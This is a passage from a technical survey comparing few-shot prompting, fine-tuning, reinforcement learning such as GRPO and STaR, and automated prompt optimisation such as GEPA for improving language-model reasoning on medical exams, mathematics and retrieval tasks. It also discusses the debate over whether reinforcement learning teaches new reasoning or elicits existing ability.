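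Some newer models show clearer gains from medical training. *Tug of Watts* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised Qwen3-14B's average accuracy on medical exams from 74.7% to 81.0%. In *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Buskila (2026) found that Google's Gemma 3 4B scored 46.4% on MedQA and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, scored 53.3%.

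Buskila also included up to three relevant passages of medical explanation in the prompt, which made no significant difference to either model. But these passages weren't worked examples, and the models had to answer without written reasoning. Many of the questions require combining several findings about a patient, so a relevant fact may not be enough to answer them. Both models also got the same prompt template, so some of the gap between them could reflect how well the template suited each one.

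*The Aloe Family Recipe for Open and Specialized Healthcare LLMs* (2025) combines medical fine-tuning with a version of Medprompt that uses 20 votes. The general Qwen2.5-7B averaged 67.0% across medical exams, its fine-tuned counterpart 70.4%, and the fine-tuned model with Medprompt 76.9%. Prompting added more than fine-tuning, but it used examples with reasoning written by the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. The paper doesn't report results for the general model with Medprompt, so the results don't show how much fine-tuning adds once a model has good prompts.

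### The same reasoning in the prompt or in training

Ferrazzi, Soroa and Agerri (2025), in *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, come closest to repeating the 2023 comparison with the same base model on both sides. They gave Qwen3-32B questions from MedQA and MedMCQA in English, Italian and Spanish, along with the correct answers and relevant Wikipedia passages, and had it write out the reasoning. They then used this reasoning in two ways with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

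Each few-shot prompt included the two training questions most similar to the test question, with the reasoning for each. Fine-tuning used 34,293 questions with reasoning. The baseline was the unchanged model, prompted with two similar questions and their answers but no reasoning. The table gives average accuracy over both models and all three languages.

| Exam | Examples with answers only | Examples with reasoning | Fine-tuning on reasoning |
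|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 58–60% | 65.2% | 63.9% |
| MedMCQA | 52.9% | 61.9% | 53.8% |
| MedExpQA | 58.5% | 62.8% | 63.2% |

The MedQA baseline is a range because it differed slightly between the two experiments. MedExpQA tests the methods on a different exam, and no examples or training data came from it.

Prompting did better on the familiar exams, with a large lead on MedMCQA. Unequal data probably explains part of this lead. The prompts could draw on more than 166,000 MedMCQA questions in each language, while the training set contained only 5,837.

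On the unfamiliar exam, the methods were almost level. In the two models that Ferrazzi and colleagues tested with both, fine-tuning raised accuracy by 4.8 points and prompting by about 4.3. They conclude that fine-tuning generalises better, but they compare its gain with prompting's average of 1.8 points over ten models, several of them much larger than these two.

In nine models, two random examples with reasoning raised MedQA accuracy by an average of 4.7 points. The examples most similar to the question raised it by about 7.7 points in the same models. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from showing how to reason through an exam question, and the rest from relevant medical content.

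Reasoning was just as important in training. Llama averaged 51.6% across the exams after fine-tuning on answers alone, slightly below its baseline of about 53%. Fine-tuning on answers with reasoning gave 54.3%, or 56.7% when Qwen3-32B had used Wikipedia to write the reasoning. Comparing fine-tuning on answers alone with prompts that include reasoning will therefore understate how well fine-tuning can work.

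Combining fine-tuning with worked examples in the prompt gave the best results. Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B beat the strongest earlier medical model in the comparison by 2.9 points without examples and by 7 points with two.

However, written reasoning doesn't always improve fine-tuning. Le (2025), in *Instruction Tuning and CoT Prompting for Contextual Medical QA with LLMs*, prompted and fine-tuned several open models on PubMedQA. Fine-tuning raised accuracy significantly, but training on chain-of-thought prompts made some of the larger models worse.

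### Clinical tasks outside the exams

Medprompt's gains on exams don't carry over reliably to the decisions a doctor makes about a patient. Chai and Zomorrodi (2025), in *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, tested Medprompt on 36 clinical cases that go step by step from symptoms to treatment. With it, GPT-4o improved from 30.8% to 50.7% at choosing diagnostic tests, but fell from 71.1% to 56.0% at listing possible diagnoses.

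The score was the share of correct options that the model selected, so a model could raise it by ordering more tests. With so few cases, most differences were not statistically significant. Choosing the most similar cases as examples did not consistently beat choosing random ones, perhaps because there were only about 11 to choose from, whereas Medprompt had thousands of exam questions to search.

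Simple few-shot prompting did much better on a larger collection of tasks based on real clinical text. *BRIDGE* (2025) reports that five random examples raised the overall scores of 91 out of 95 models.

Adding examples to a prompt can also lower scores. *Development and expert evaluation of a culturally adapted large language model* describes a model that helps students practise interviewing patients in Malay, and compares a fine-tuned version with the same base model given 0, 5 or 15 examples. The fine-tuned version had the highest average score, and the base model scored lower with 5 or 15 examples than with none. An automated judge gave these scores, and its criteria may have matched the style of the fine-tuning data, which would favour the fine-tuned model whether or not students learned more from it.

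## Reinforcement learning on mathematics and what the base model could already do

In the medical studies, a larger model usually wrote the reasoning that a smaller one trained on. A model can also train on its own reasoning if a program can check the final answer. Mathematics suits this well because comparing a number with the correct one takes no judgement. Models trained this way get far more problems right on the first try. Researchers disagree about whether the training teaches new ways to reason or only makes the model more likely to write solutions it could already produce occasionally.

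### Keeping the chains that worked

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) described an early version in *STaR*, short for "Self-Taught Reasoner". It works in rounds:

1. With a few worked examples in its prompt, the model writes a chain of thought and an answer for every training question.
2. The software discards the chains that end in a wrong answer.
3. For those questions, the model gets the correct answer as a hint and tries to write a chain that leads to it.
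4. The researchers fine-tune the original base model on all the successful chains, without the hints, and the new model starts the next round.

The STaR experiments on CommonsenseQA used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. With solved examples in its prompt, GPT-J got 20.9% of questions right when it answered directly, about the same as guessing among five options, and 36.6% when the examples included reasoning. Fine-tuning on answers alone gave 60.0%, and STaR gave 72.5%. This is one of the cleaner comparisons of the three methods because they all started from the same weights.

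A model given the answer as a hint can reach it through faulty reasoning, and STaR's check would not catch this because, like Medprompt's, it covers only the final answer.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts STaR among the precursors of today's reasoning models. Like reinforcement learning, STaR has the model make attempts, checks them and makes the successful ones more probable. But STaR discards the failed attempts, whereas reinforcement learning also learns from them.

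### One update with eight answers

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and a program gives each one a reward r of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each answer then gets a score, called its advantage, that compares it with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r).

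Suppose two of eight answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one were right, it would score about 2.6, so training reinforces a right answer more strongly when right answers are rarer.

The update makes every token in a positively scored answer more probable and every token in a negatively scored one less probable. If ρ is a token's probability under the new weights divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, the optimiser tries to increase

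min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

averaged over all tokens and answers. The clip function stops ρ at the two limits. With a typical ε of 0.2, there is nothing more to gain from a token in a right answer once its probability has risen by 20%, so one lucky batch can't change the model too much. The version that Chen, He and Zhao (2026) set out in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* also includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. The model then writes fresh answers with its new weights, and the process repeats.

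Nobody grades the individual steps, so every token in a correct answer gets the same credit, even if it is part of a mistake that didn't affect the result.

If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every score is 0. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), Cai, Fang and colleagues point out that the hardest problems, which the model most needs to learn from, therefore have no effect on its weights.

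How often this happens depends on the model. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, sampled groups of four answers near the start of training. In 90% of Llama-3.1-8B's groups, all four answers got the same reward, nearly always 0. For Qwen2.5-7B it was 43%. The same training can therefore give two models very different amounts of feedback.

### Pass@k and the base model's lead

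To find out whether a trained model can solve problems that its base model can't, researchers compare the two models' pass@k. If each sample solves a problem with probability p, at least one of k independent samples does so with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each sample has a p = 5% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one of k independent samples is correct is 5% for k = 1, 34% for k = 8 and 96% for k = 64. Averaged over a test, this chance measures how reliable the model is when k = 1, and what share of the problems it can solve at all when k is large.

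Training can move these two in opposite directions. The invented test below has only two problems.

| | Success rate, problem 1 | Success rate, problem 2 | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 5% | 17.5% | 98% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The trained models did better with one sample, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of samples. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9% with 128 samples. Results were similar for code and for problems with images.

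In one of the team's own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Six different reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. On the 2024 AIME, the base model could also solve almost every problem that its trained version could solve.

Yue and colleagues then found that the trained model's solutions were about as probable under the base model as the base model's own most likely solutions. This is weaker evidence than the pass@k curves, because it covers only two competition problems with 16 answers each.

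By contrast, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from the chains of thought of R1, a stronger model, scored well above its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that imitation can teach a model new reasoning, while reinforcement learning as practised in early 2025 mostly makes it more efficient at sampling reasoning it already had. Their mathematics models had mainly trained on GSM8K and MATH, so the result may partly reflect how easy those problems were for the models.

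### Lucky answers

A model can score well by guessing when k is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that picked among them at random would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴) of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 tries.

Yue and colleagues read some of the chains to rule out guessing. They found at least one correct chain for 24 of the 25 GSM8K problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time. On similarly hard AIME problems, they found one for five out of six, excluding an ambiguous case. Guessing also can't explain the results on code, where a program has to pass a set of tests. But in 2025 Wen and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion about reinforcement learning by counting an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were right.

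Chen and colleagues show that occasionally getting a hard problem right during reinforcement learning may do little to help a model improve on it. They tracked training problems that small Qwen and Llama models initially solved less than 10% of the time. On many of these problems, the models never produced a right answer. Of the rest, the models improved on only about half, even though they occasionally earned a reward on the others.

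Replaying earlier successes, so that every problem had one right answer in eight, didn't help with the half of the problems that the model had failed to learn. Neither did loosening the clip on training updates or removing the penalty for drifting from the starting model. When the researchers read the right answers to these problems, they often found incoherent or plainly wrong steps. Rewarding such a chain makes the model more likely to repeat a lucky answer but doesn't teach it how to solve the problem. A base model can therefore get credit at k = 256 for problems on which none of its reasoning is sound.

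### Problems the base model almost never solves

Mingjie Liu and colleagues took the opposite side in *ProRL* (2025), training a model for much longer than usual. Their model made progress on puzzles with shapes built from letters, where the base model did poorly, according to *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). Training on a large mixture of problems makes it hard to tell how a model learned a new strategy, so Sun and colleagues built a more controlled test.

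Manufactoria is a 2010 browser game about factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Researchers invented a small programming language for it. A program can remove a colour from the front of a tape and branch on what it finds, or add a colour to the end. In one family of puzzles, the program has to accept every tape that contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct couldn't solve any of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

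Ordinary reinforcement learning produced no improvement, as expected when every answer in a group is wrong. The team then gave partial credit for the share of test cases that a program passed. Partial scores rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, with almost no complete solutions. When the team returned to rewarding only complete solutions, the model kept failing for about 450 steps and then abruptly learned to solve nearly every problem.

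This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning taught the model something new, because the reward never gave it a solution. But the method failed on a harder family of puzzles, where the model still solved none. Practice on easier puzzles could replace the partial credit only if those puzzles resembled the target. Pattern-matching puzzles prepared the model well, but equally difficult puzzles about reading colours as binary numbers did not.

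Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* how practising easy tasks could enable a model to solve hard ones. If a problem takes five independent steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. If training raises each step to 70%, the probability rises to 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The model can now sometimes solve a problem that had looked impossible, just by becoming more reliable at steps it could already do.

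They tested this with unusual systems of calculation. In one, letters stand for the numbers 0 to 25 and wrap around after Z, so combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B. The models trained only on single operations and then had to chain two to five of them. Of the test questions that the base models failed in all 128 attempts, the trained models solved 22.6% at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60%. Performance on some single operations got worse, mostly in the Llama and Gemma models.

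Plain reinforcement learning on competition mathematics still shows little of this. Cai and colleagues tested five models in 2026 and found that it lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points. When they added solutions from a teacher, pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models. In each of three rounds, they sampled up to 256 answers per problem to find problems the model could barely solve or narrowly failed to solve. They fine-tuned the model on the teacher's solutions to 20 of those problems, then ran reinforcement learning. Although they used only a few dozen solutions, the result agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding that new reasoning comes more easily from a teacher than from a model's own samples.

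The choice of problems may explain much of the disagreement. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reinforcement learning added real ability mainly when pre-training had left room for improvement and the practice problems were at the edge of what the model could do. A model has little to learn from problems it already finds easy and gets no feedback from impossible ones.

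### Training on one problem, or with random rewards

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that training on one problem, which can't teach a model much mathematics, raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.0% to 73.6%. All but 8.6 points of the gain came from giving answers in the expected format.

The test score kept rising after the model had mastered its one training problem. The paper attributes this mainly to the part of the loss that makes rewarded answers more probable. Encouraging varied answers also helped. Without it, the model improved little after about step 150, when its training score levelled off.

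Shao and colleagues (2025) went further and assigned rewards at random. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the improvement had to come from something already in the model. They trace it to the clipping step, which on balance favours tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. This led Qwen to write its reasoning as computer code more often, which helped it answer correctly.

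Random rewards did little or nothing for Llama and OLMo models. Wu and colleagues (2025) suspect in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen had seen many of the test problems during pre-training. They found that only correct rewards gave steady gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. So the result with random rewards is good evidence about Qwen on popular tests, but not about reinforcement learning in general.

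### Thirteen trained numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, limited the size of the change instead of the amount of data. Their method starts by finding the dominant directions of each weight matrix W, described by matrices U, Σ and V. The update is then

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ,

where each P is a small random matrix that stays fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, and many layers can share them.

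Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K by training only 13 parameters. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 parameters reached only 83%. Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to how much information each method has to store. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce every token of a given solution, including wording that doesn't affect the result. A right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit per answer, all of it about whether the answer is correct.

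The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, which is far too little to store a knowledge of arithmetic. Donoway and colleagues measure how much information training adds to the weights, and by that measure this is a clear case of elicitation. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training mainly changed its style, perhaps by making its answers longer.

The size of the gain is less certain, because the paper also gives a GSM8K score of 88.2% for the same model before this training. That figure comes from earlier work and leaves a gain of only 3.6 points. Across six mathematics tests, the average rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training all 7.6 billion weights gave 55.2%. The Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen to reach the same performance.

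Kulkarni and colleagues repeated the experiment on ten models in October 2026. Training four parameters with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 by 6.9 points. Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B gained at most 1.9 points with four or fewer trained parameters. Kulkarni and colleagues couldn't distinguish the gains from noise on the instruction-tuned Qwen models, which include the one used for the original headline result. They point out that these models had already been through reinforcement learning.

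When there are so few numbers to set, training doesn't need gradients. Kulkarni and colleagues used a search that tries values, counts how many problems the model solves and chooses the next values to try. With up to four numbers, the search generally did as well as GRPO or better.

### Better answers without any training

How the software chooses tokens can matter more than a small amount of training. It can draw each token at random or use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Kulkarni and colleagues tested both methods on Qwen2.5-7B, before and after using reinforcement learning on the MATH training set to train four parameters.

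| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K, sampled | GSM8K, greedy | MATH-500, sampled | MATH-500, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 64.9% | 88.0% | 43.5% | 64.0% |
| After training | 73.3% | 86.9% | 51.0% | 63.9% |

Greedy decoding raised the untrained model's scores by more than 20 points on both tests. Training raised the sampled scores but left the greedy scores unchanged or slightly lower. In this case, reinforcement learning seems to have made the model's random samples more like the answers it already gave under greedy decoding. If a study reported only sampled scores, this change would look like better reasoning.

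Greedy decoding picks one token at a time, so it can miss the most probable complete answer. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) favour answers that are probable as a whole by sampling each in proportion to pᵅ, where p is the base model's probability for the complete answer and α is greater than 1. With α = 4, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. Nobody can calculate this for every possible answer, so they use software to rewrite part of an answer repeatedly, comparing probabilities each time to determine whether to keep the new version.

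This method nearly matched reinforcement learning on single attempts at mathematics, code and science questions, and sometimes beat it, without changing the weights. It also kept more of the variety across repeated samples that reinforcement learning tends to reduce. However, it needs much more computation for every question, because the model writes a lot of text that it then discards.

### What changes inside the model

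If a base model can already carry out the individual reasoning steps, training may mainly change when the model uses them. Venhoff and colleagues tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025). They looked for patterns of internal activation that go with particular steps, such as setting up an equation or checking a result. They then used a reasoning model to determine when each step was due, and added the matching pattern to the base model's activations at that point.

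The base model still wrote the text with its original weights. In the best case, the combination closed 91% of the gap to the reasoning model on GSM8K and MATH-500, and the added patterns acted on only 12% of the tokens. This supports the view that the base model could already carry out the reasoning steps but did not use them at the right times. However, the timing came from a model that had learned it in training, and knowing when to abandon an approach is arguably a large part of being good at mathematics.

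Another 2025 study, by Shenzhi Wang and colleagues, found a similar concentration in the text itself. Most tokens in a chain of thought are nearly certain given the preceding text, but a minority are forks, where the model could continue in several ways, for instance by making an assumption or turning back with a word like "however". Applying reinforcement learning only to the 20% of tokens the model was least certain about improved Qwen3-8B about as much as training on all of them.

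Chen and colleagues examined the direction in which a right answer to each problem would move the model's weights. Easy problems pushed the weights in similar directions, so practice on one helped with the others. The directions for persistently hard problems had little in common with those for easy problems or with each other. Rewording the problems didn't change this, but extensive further training on mathematics before reinforcement learning did. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning builds on representations it can't easily create.

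### How many failures count as "can't"

Whether a success after training counts as teaching or elicitation can depend on how many attempts the model was given before training. Wang and colleagues' five-step example is a problem that a model solves 0.24% of the time. In 128 attempts, the model has a 27% chance of solving it at least once, so most experimenters would record it as unsolvable and credit any later success to teaching. In 2,000 attempts, the chance is over 99%, and a later success with the same model and training would count as elicitation.

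Failing 128 times in a row is also compatible with a true success rate as high as 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence. The Manufactoria result is firmer because the model failed 128 times on each of 100 similar puzzles. With no success in 12,800 attempts, the average success rate is unlikely to be above about 0.02%.

An experiment to separate elicitation from teaching would need to fix the sampling allowance in advance and then measure success rates far below it. Drawing a billion samples from the base model is impractical, but the trained model offers a shortcut. If p(z) is the base model's probability of writing a chain z and q(z) is the trained model's, the base model's success rate is the average of

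p(z) / q(z)

over chains drawn from the trained model, counting wrong chains as zero. This holds if the trained model could also write every right chain that the base model could. If it has lost some of them, the estimate comes out too low. It is also noisy for long chains, since each ratio multiplies together thousands of small differences. Measuring one step at a time, as Wang and colleagues did, avoids much of the noise but requires problems that divide neatly into steps.

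The experimenter could also train two more copies of the base model, one with random rewards and one with only a few bytes of adjustable weights. If either learned to solve the problems, the base model must already have had nearly everything it needed. If only full training with correct rewards worked, and the base model's estimated success rate was one in a billion, it would be more accurate to say that training taught the model to solve the problems, since nobody could have found those solutions by sampling.

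## Prompt rewriting compared with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning reduces each attempt at a problem to a score, even though the transcript of the attempt may show what went wrong. Prompt optimisation leaves the model's weights unchanged and automatically searches for the instructions that give the best score. Recent versions use a language model to read the transcripts. Whether this beats reinforcement learning depends heavily on how many attempts each method gets.

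### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a widely used method of this kind. It starts from a short instruction, a set of training problems and a separate set of validation problems, and repeats this cycle:

1. The software picks a prompt from its collection, which at first contains only the starting instruction.
2. The model attempts three training problems with that prompt. The software records the reasoning, the answers, the scores and any feedback in words, such as a compiler's error message or a list of documents that a search missed.
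3. A language model reads the prompt and this record, looks for the cause of the failures and writes a new version of the instruction.
4. The model attempts the same three problems with the new prompt. If the score doesn't improve, the software throws the new prompt away.
5. If the score does improve, the software tests the new prompt on every validation problem and adds it to the collection.

When the budget runs out, the software returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

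In step 1, the software chooses among prompts that have the best score on at least one validation problem, and favours those that lead on many. Suppose prompt A solves problems 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves only problem 4, and prompt C solves problems 1 and 2. The software keeps B, because nothing else solves problem 4, and drops C, because A solves the same problems and one more. This keeps unusual strategies available long enough to be improved. On four tasks, GEPA raised the average score of Qwen3-8B by 12.4 points, while a version that always revised the prompt with the best average raised it by 6.1.

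One of the tasks, HotpotQA, asks questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles. After a first search, the model has to write a second search query. The starting instruction only named the inputs and the output. The version that GEPA evolved for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini is about a page long, and part of it amounts to this:

> The first search usually covers only one part of the question. Work out which document is still missing and search for that instead of rephrasing the question. If the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, search for the region.

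GEPA's prompts consist mostly of general advice, with very few solved examples. On Qwen3-8B, GEPA averaged 54.9% over six tasks, compared with 47.8% for MIPROv2, an older optimiser that searches for instructions and few-shot examples together. GEPA's prompts were also up to nine times shorter.

### A six-point lead over a short training run

Agrawal and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm from the previous section, on the same six tasks.

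| Task | Starting prompt | Reinforcement learning | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions across several articles (HotpotQA) | 42.3% | 43.3% | 62.3% |
| Finding evidence for a claim (HoVer) | 35.3% | 38.7% | 52.3% |
| Protecting private details in a request (PUPA) | 80.8% | 86.7% | 91.9% |
| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 36.9% | 35.9% | 38.6% |
| Mixed mathematics (LiveBench-Math) | 48.7% | 51.3% | 52.0% |
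| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 27.3% | 38.0% | 32.0% |
| Average | 45.2% | 48.9% | 54.9% |

The paper gives GEPA's average lead over reinforcement learning as 6%, meaning 6 percentage points, which is a relative gain of 12%. More than nine-tenths of that lead comes from HotpotQA and HoVer, which both depend on writing good search queries. Reinforcement learning did better on the AIME.

The paper's other headline figure is that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer trial runs, or scored attempts at a problem, than reinforcement learning. This is the best case, from IFBench, where GEPA found its final prompt after 678 runs. Reinforcement learning used 24,000 on every task. GEPA's whole budget is a fairer basis for comparison, because nobody knows in advance when a search will find its best prompt. That budget averaged 3,936 runs, about a sixth of what reinforcement learning used.

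GEPA also received more information from each run than reinforcement learning did. On the search tasks, its feedback listed the documents the model had not yet found, while reinforcement learning received only a number. This is an advantage wherever such feedback exists, but it means the experiment compares two kinds of feedback as well as comparing rewriting prompts with updating weights.

The results in the reinforcement learning column are suspect, because the model improved by only one point on HotpotQA after 24,000 attempts. Either the task is poorly suited to reinforcement learning or the training had barely started.

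### What happens when training continues

In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), who include GEPA's lead author, trained the same model for much longer. They compared prompt search, reinforcement learning and a method that alternates between the two. Their tasks included predicting what a Python function returns and a hard version of HoVer in which the model writes one search query to find the articles needed to check a claim.

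| | Code-output prediction | Hard fact verification |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 22.8% | 2.6% |
| Prompt search alone | 30.2% | 10.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, measured | 41.4% | 19.7% |
| Alternating, measured | 43.7% | 22.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, fitted ceiling | 43.0% | 17.3% |
| Alternating, fitted ceiling | 47.4% | 25.0% |

Tiwari and colleagues estimated the ceilings by fitting an S-shaped curve to the scores recorded during training and taking the level at which it flattens. On fact verification, however, the best measured score for reinforcement learning is 2.4 points above its fitted ceiling. Choosing the best of many noisy checkpoints inflates the measured score, but a ceiling that a model can exceed by that much is a rough guide at best. Alternating led by 3.2 points on this task in measured scores, compared with 7.7 points in fitted ceilings.

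Reinforcement learning clearly beat prompt search on both measures, the reverse of what Agrawal and colleagues found. Much of the conflict comes from the training budget, because prompt search improves quickly and then levels off, while reinforcement learning keeps improving slowly for much longer. Each training step in the longer runs used 256 attempts, so a budget of 24,000 attempts would have run out after 94 steps. The code-output scores for the two trained models come from step 1,100, after about 280,000 attempts in the main training loop, nearly 12 times that budget.

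One of Tiwari and colleagues' control experiments supports this explanation. They optimised the prompt once, then kept it fixed during reinforcement learning. The model scored 41.5% on code and 19.3% on fact verification, almost the same as without the optimised prompt. The prompt helped at first, but reinforcement learning eventually taught the model the same things.

The budget may not explain everything. The two teams used different tasks, and in their main comparison Agrawal and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, though they got a similar result when they trained all the weights on one version of HoVer. Running their original six tasks for 280,000 attempts would settle the question, but neither paper did.

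The short comparison is the relevant one for a developer who can run only a few thousand attempts or has no access to the weights. Running GEPA on all six tasks with GPT-4.1 Mini cost $86.

### Alternating between prompts and weights

In the alternating method, GEPA revises the prompts after every six steps of reinforcement learning, using the model's current weights. It keeps four or eight prompts instead of one. For each problem, the model writes eight answers, divided evenly among the prompts, and training compares all eight. An answer can therefore score above average because it had a better prompt or better reasoning.

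This helps most when the base model almost never succeeds, which leaves reinforcement learning with nothing to learn from. On a path-finding puzzle where this was the case, reinforcement learning alone stayed near zero for about 250 steps. With alternation, the score began to rise after about 50 steps, because the written feedback showed where a path had failed and the revised prompts soon produced a few successes to learn from.

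GPT-5.2, a much stronger model than Qwen3-8B, revised the prompts, so some of the gain may come from its advice. The evolved prompts read like checklists of past mistakes. For code, they include warnings against inventing a number when a calculation gets long and against correcting an apparent bug instead of following the code as written.

Alternating between prompt rewriting and reinforcement learning matched the best score of reinforcement learning alone in a third of the steps on code and fact verification, and in about 70% of the steps on mathematics. Including the attempts used in the prompt search, the total number of attempts fell by 51% on code and fact verification and by 16% on mathematics. The saving in time is smaller. On code, each step took 329 seconds instead of 163.

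### What remains without the prompt

A model trained by reinforcement learning needs no special prompt, whereas the gain from an optimised prompt is lost when the prompt is removed. Alternating between prompt optimisation and reinforcement learning may produce weights and prompts that work well only together. On code-output prediction, a model trained this way scored 43.1% with its optimised prompt and 25.1% without it, barely above the base model. A model trained for about as long with reinforcement learning alone scored 38.1% without an optimised prompt.

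How the gain divided between the prompt and the weights varied by task. On fact verification, the trained weights alone scored 11.6%, the evolved prompt alone 10.6%, and the two together 21.2%. On mathematics, nearly all of the gain came from the weights. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to the base model for that task, a version of Qwen3-8B they had fine-tuned themselves, which was worse at following instructions.

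To measure how far training moves a model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For the choice of one token, with p the trained model's probabilities and q the base model's, it is

KL = Σ p(token) · log(p(token) / q(token)),

summed over all possible tokens. It is 0 if the two models agree. If the base model divides its probability equally between two tokens and the trained model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37. Averaging over many positions in text that the trained model writes gives its overall drift.

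At the same score, models trained by alternating had drifted up to 70% less than models trained by reinforcement learning alone. Part of this difference comes from how drift and score were measured. In a test on medical questions, for which the paper gives the details, Tiwari and colleagues measured the score with the optimised prompt but drift without it, so any gain from the prompt raised the score without adding to the drift. On mathematics, where the prompt did little, models trained either way drifted equally far for the same score.

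To test whether less drift means less forgetting, Tiwari and colleagues removed the optimised prompts and gave the models other tasks, including some from other subjects. Average scores were about the same for both methods, so the smaller drift brought no visible benefit in this test.

The clearest difference appeared when a trained model had to learn a new task. Tiwari and colleagues trained models on mathematics or physics, then gave each 400 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning on hard fact verification. The model that had learned mathematics through reinforcement learning alone fell to about 0% within 40 steps and never recovered. The model that had learned it by alternating prompt rewriting with reinforcement learning did almost as well on the new task as an untouched base model. After physics training, the gap between the two methods was much smaller, 24.2% against 19.9%.

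The evidence that drift explains these failures is weak. The worst failure came after mathematics, the one task where alternating had not reduced drift at a given score. In another experiment, the models learned fact verification, code-output prediction and physics in turn, with 200 steps for each. Reinforcement learning alone stalled on code at 20.4%. Adding a penalty for drifting from the base model gave 20.2%, and mixing in problems from the earlier task gave 19.1%. Optimising the prompt once at the start of each task gave 34.2%, and alternating throughout gave 40.6%.

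All of these models kept their scores on fact verification, so forgetting was not the problem either. In this experiment, a fresh prompt for the new task accounted for most of the effect. That can't explain the recovery after mathematics, because the second round of training there used no optimised prompts. The weights must also have differed in some way that KL divergence doesn't capture well.

### When there is a better prompt to find

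Prompt search has nothing to work with if every prompt gives about the same score. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, turn this into a test of whether a task suits the method. Suppose a search tries N prompts on one question and samples M answers for each, and prompt n leads to a right answer with probability pₙ. The expected variance of the measured scores is

(N − 1)/N² · Σₙ pₙ(1 − pₙ)/M + (1/N) · Σₙ (pₙ − p̄)²,

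where p̄ is the average of the pₙ. The part before the plus sign is luck, which shrinks as M grows. The part after it is the real difference between prompts, and more sampling doesn't change it.

Luck can easily hide a useful improvement. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly with one prompt and a 54% chance with another. In a test of 30 questions with one attempt at each, the worse prompt would score at least as well as the better one more than 40% of the time.

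Gao and colleagues measured how much Qwen3-4B-Instruct's scores varied because of the prompt and how much because of chance. On instruction following, the prompt had a much larger effect than chance, and GEPA raised the model's score on IFBench from 35.0% to 39.1%. On the 2024 AIME, chance had the larger effect. The prompt that GEPA produced using those problems scored 46.9% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 47.0% for the original prompt.

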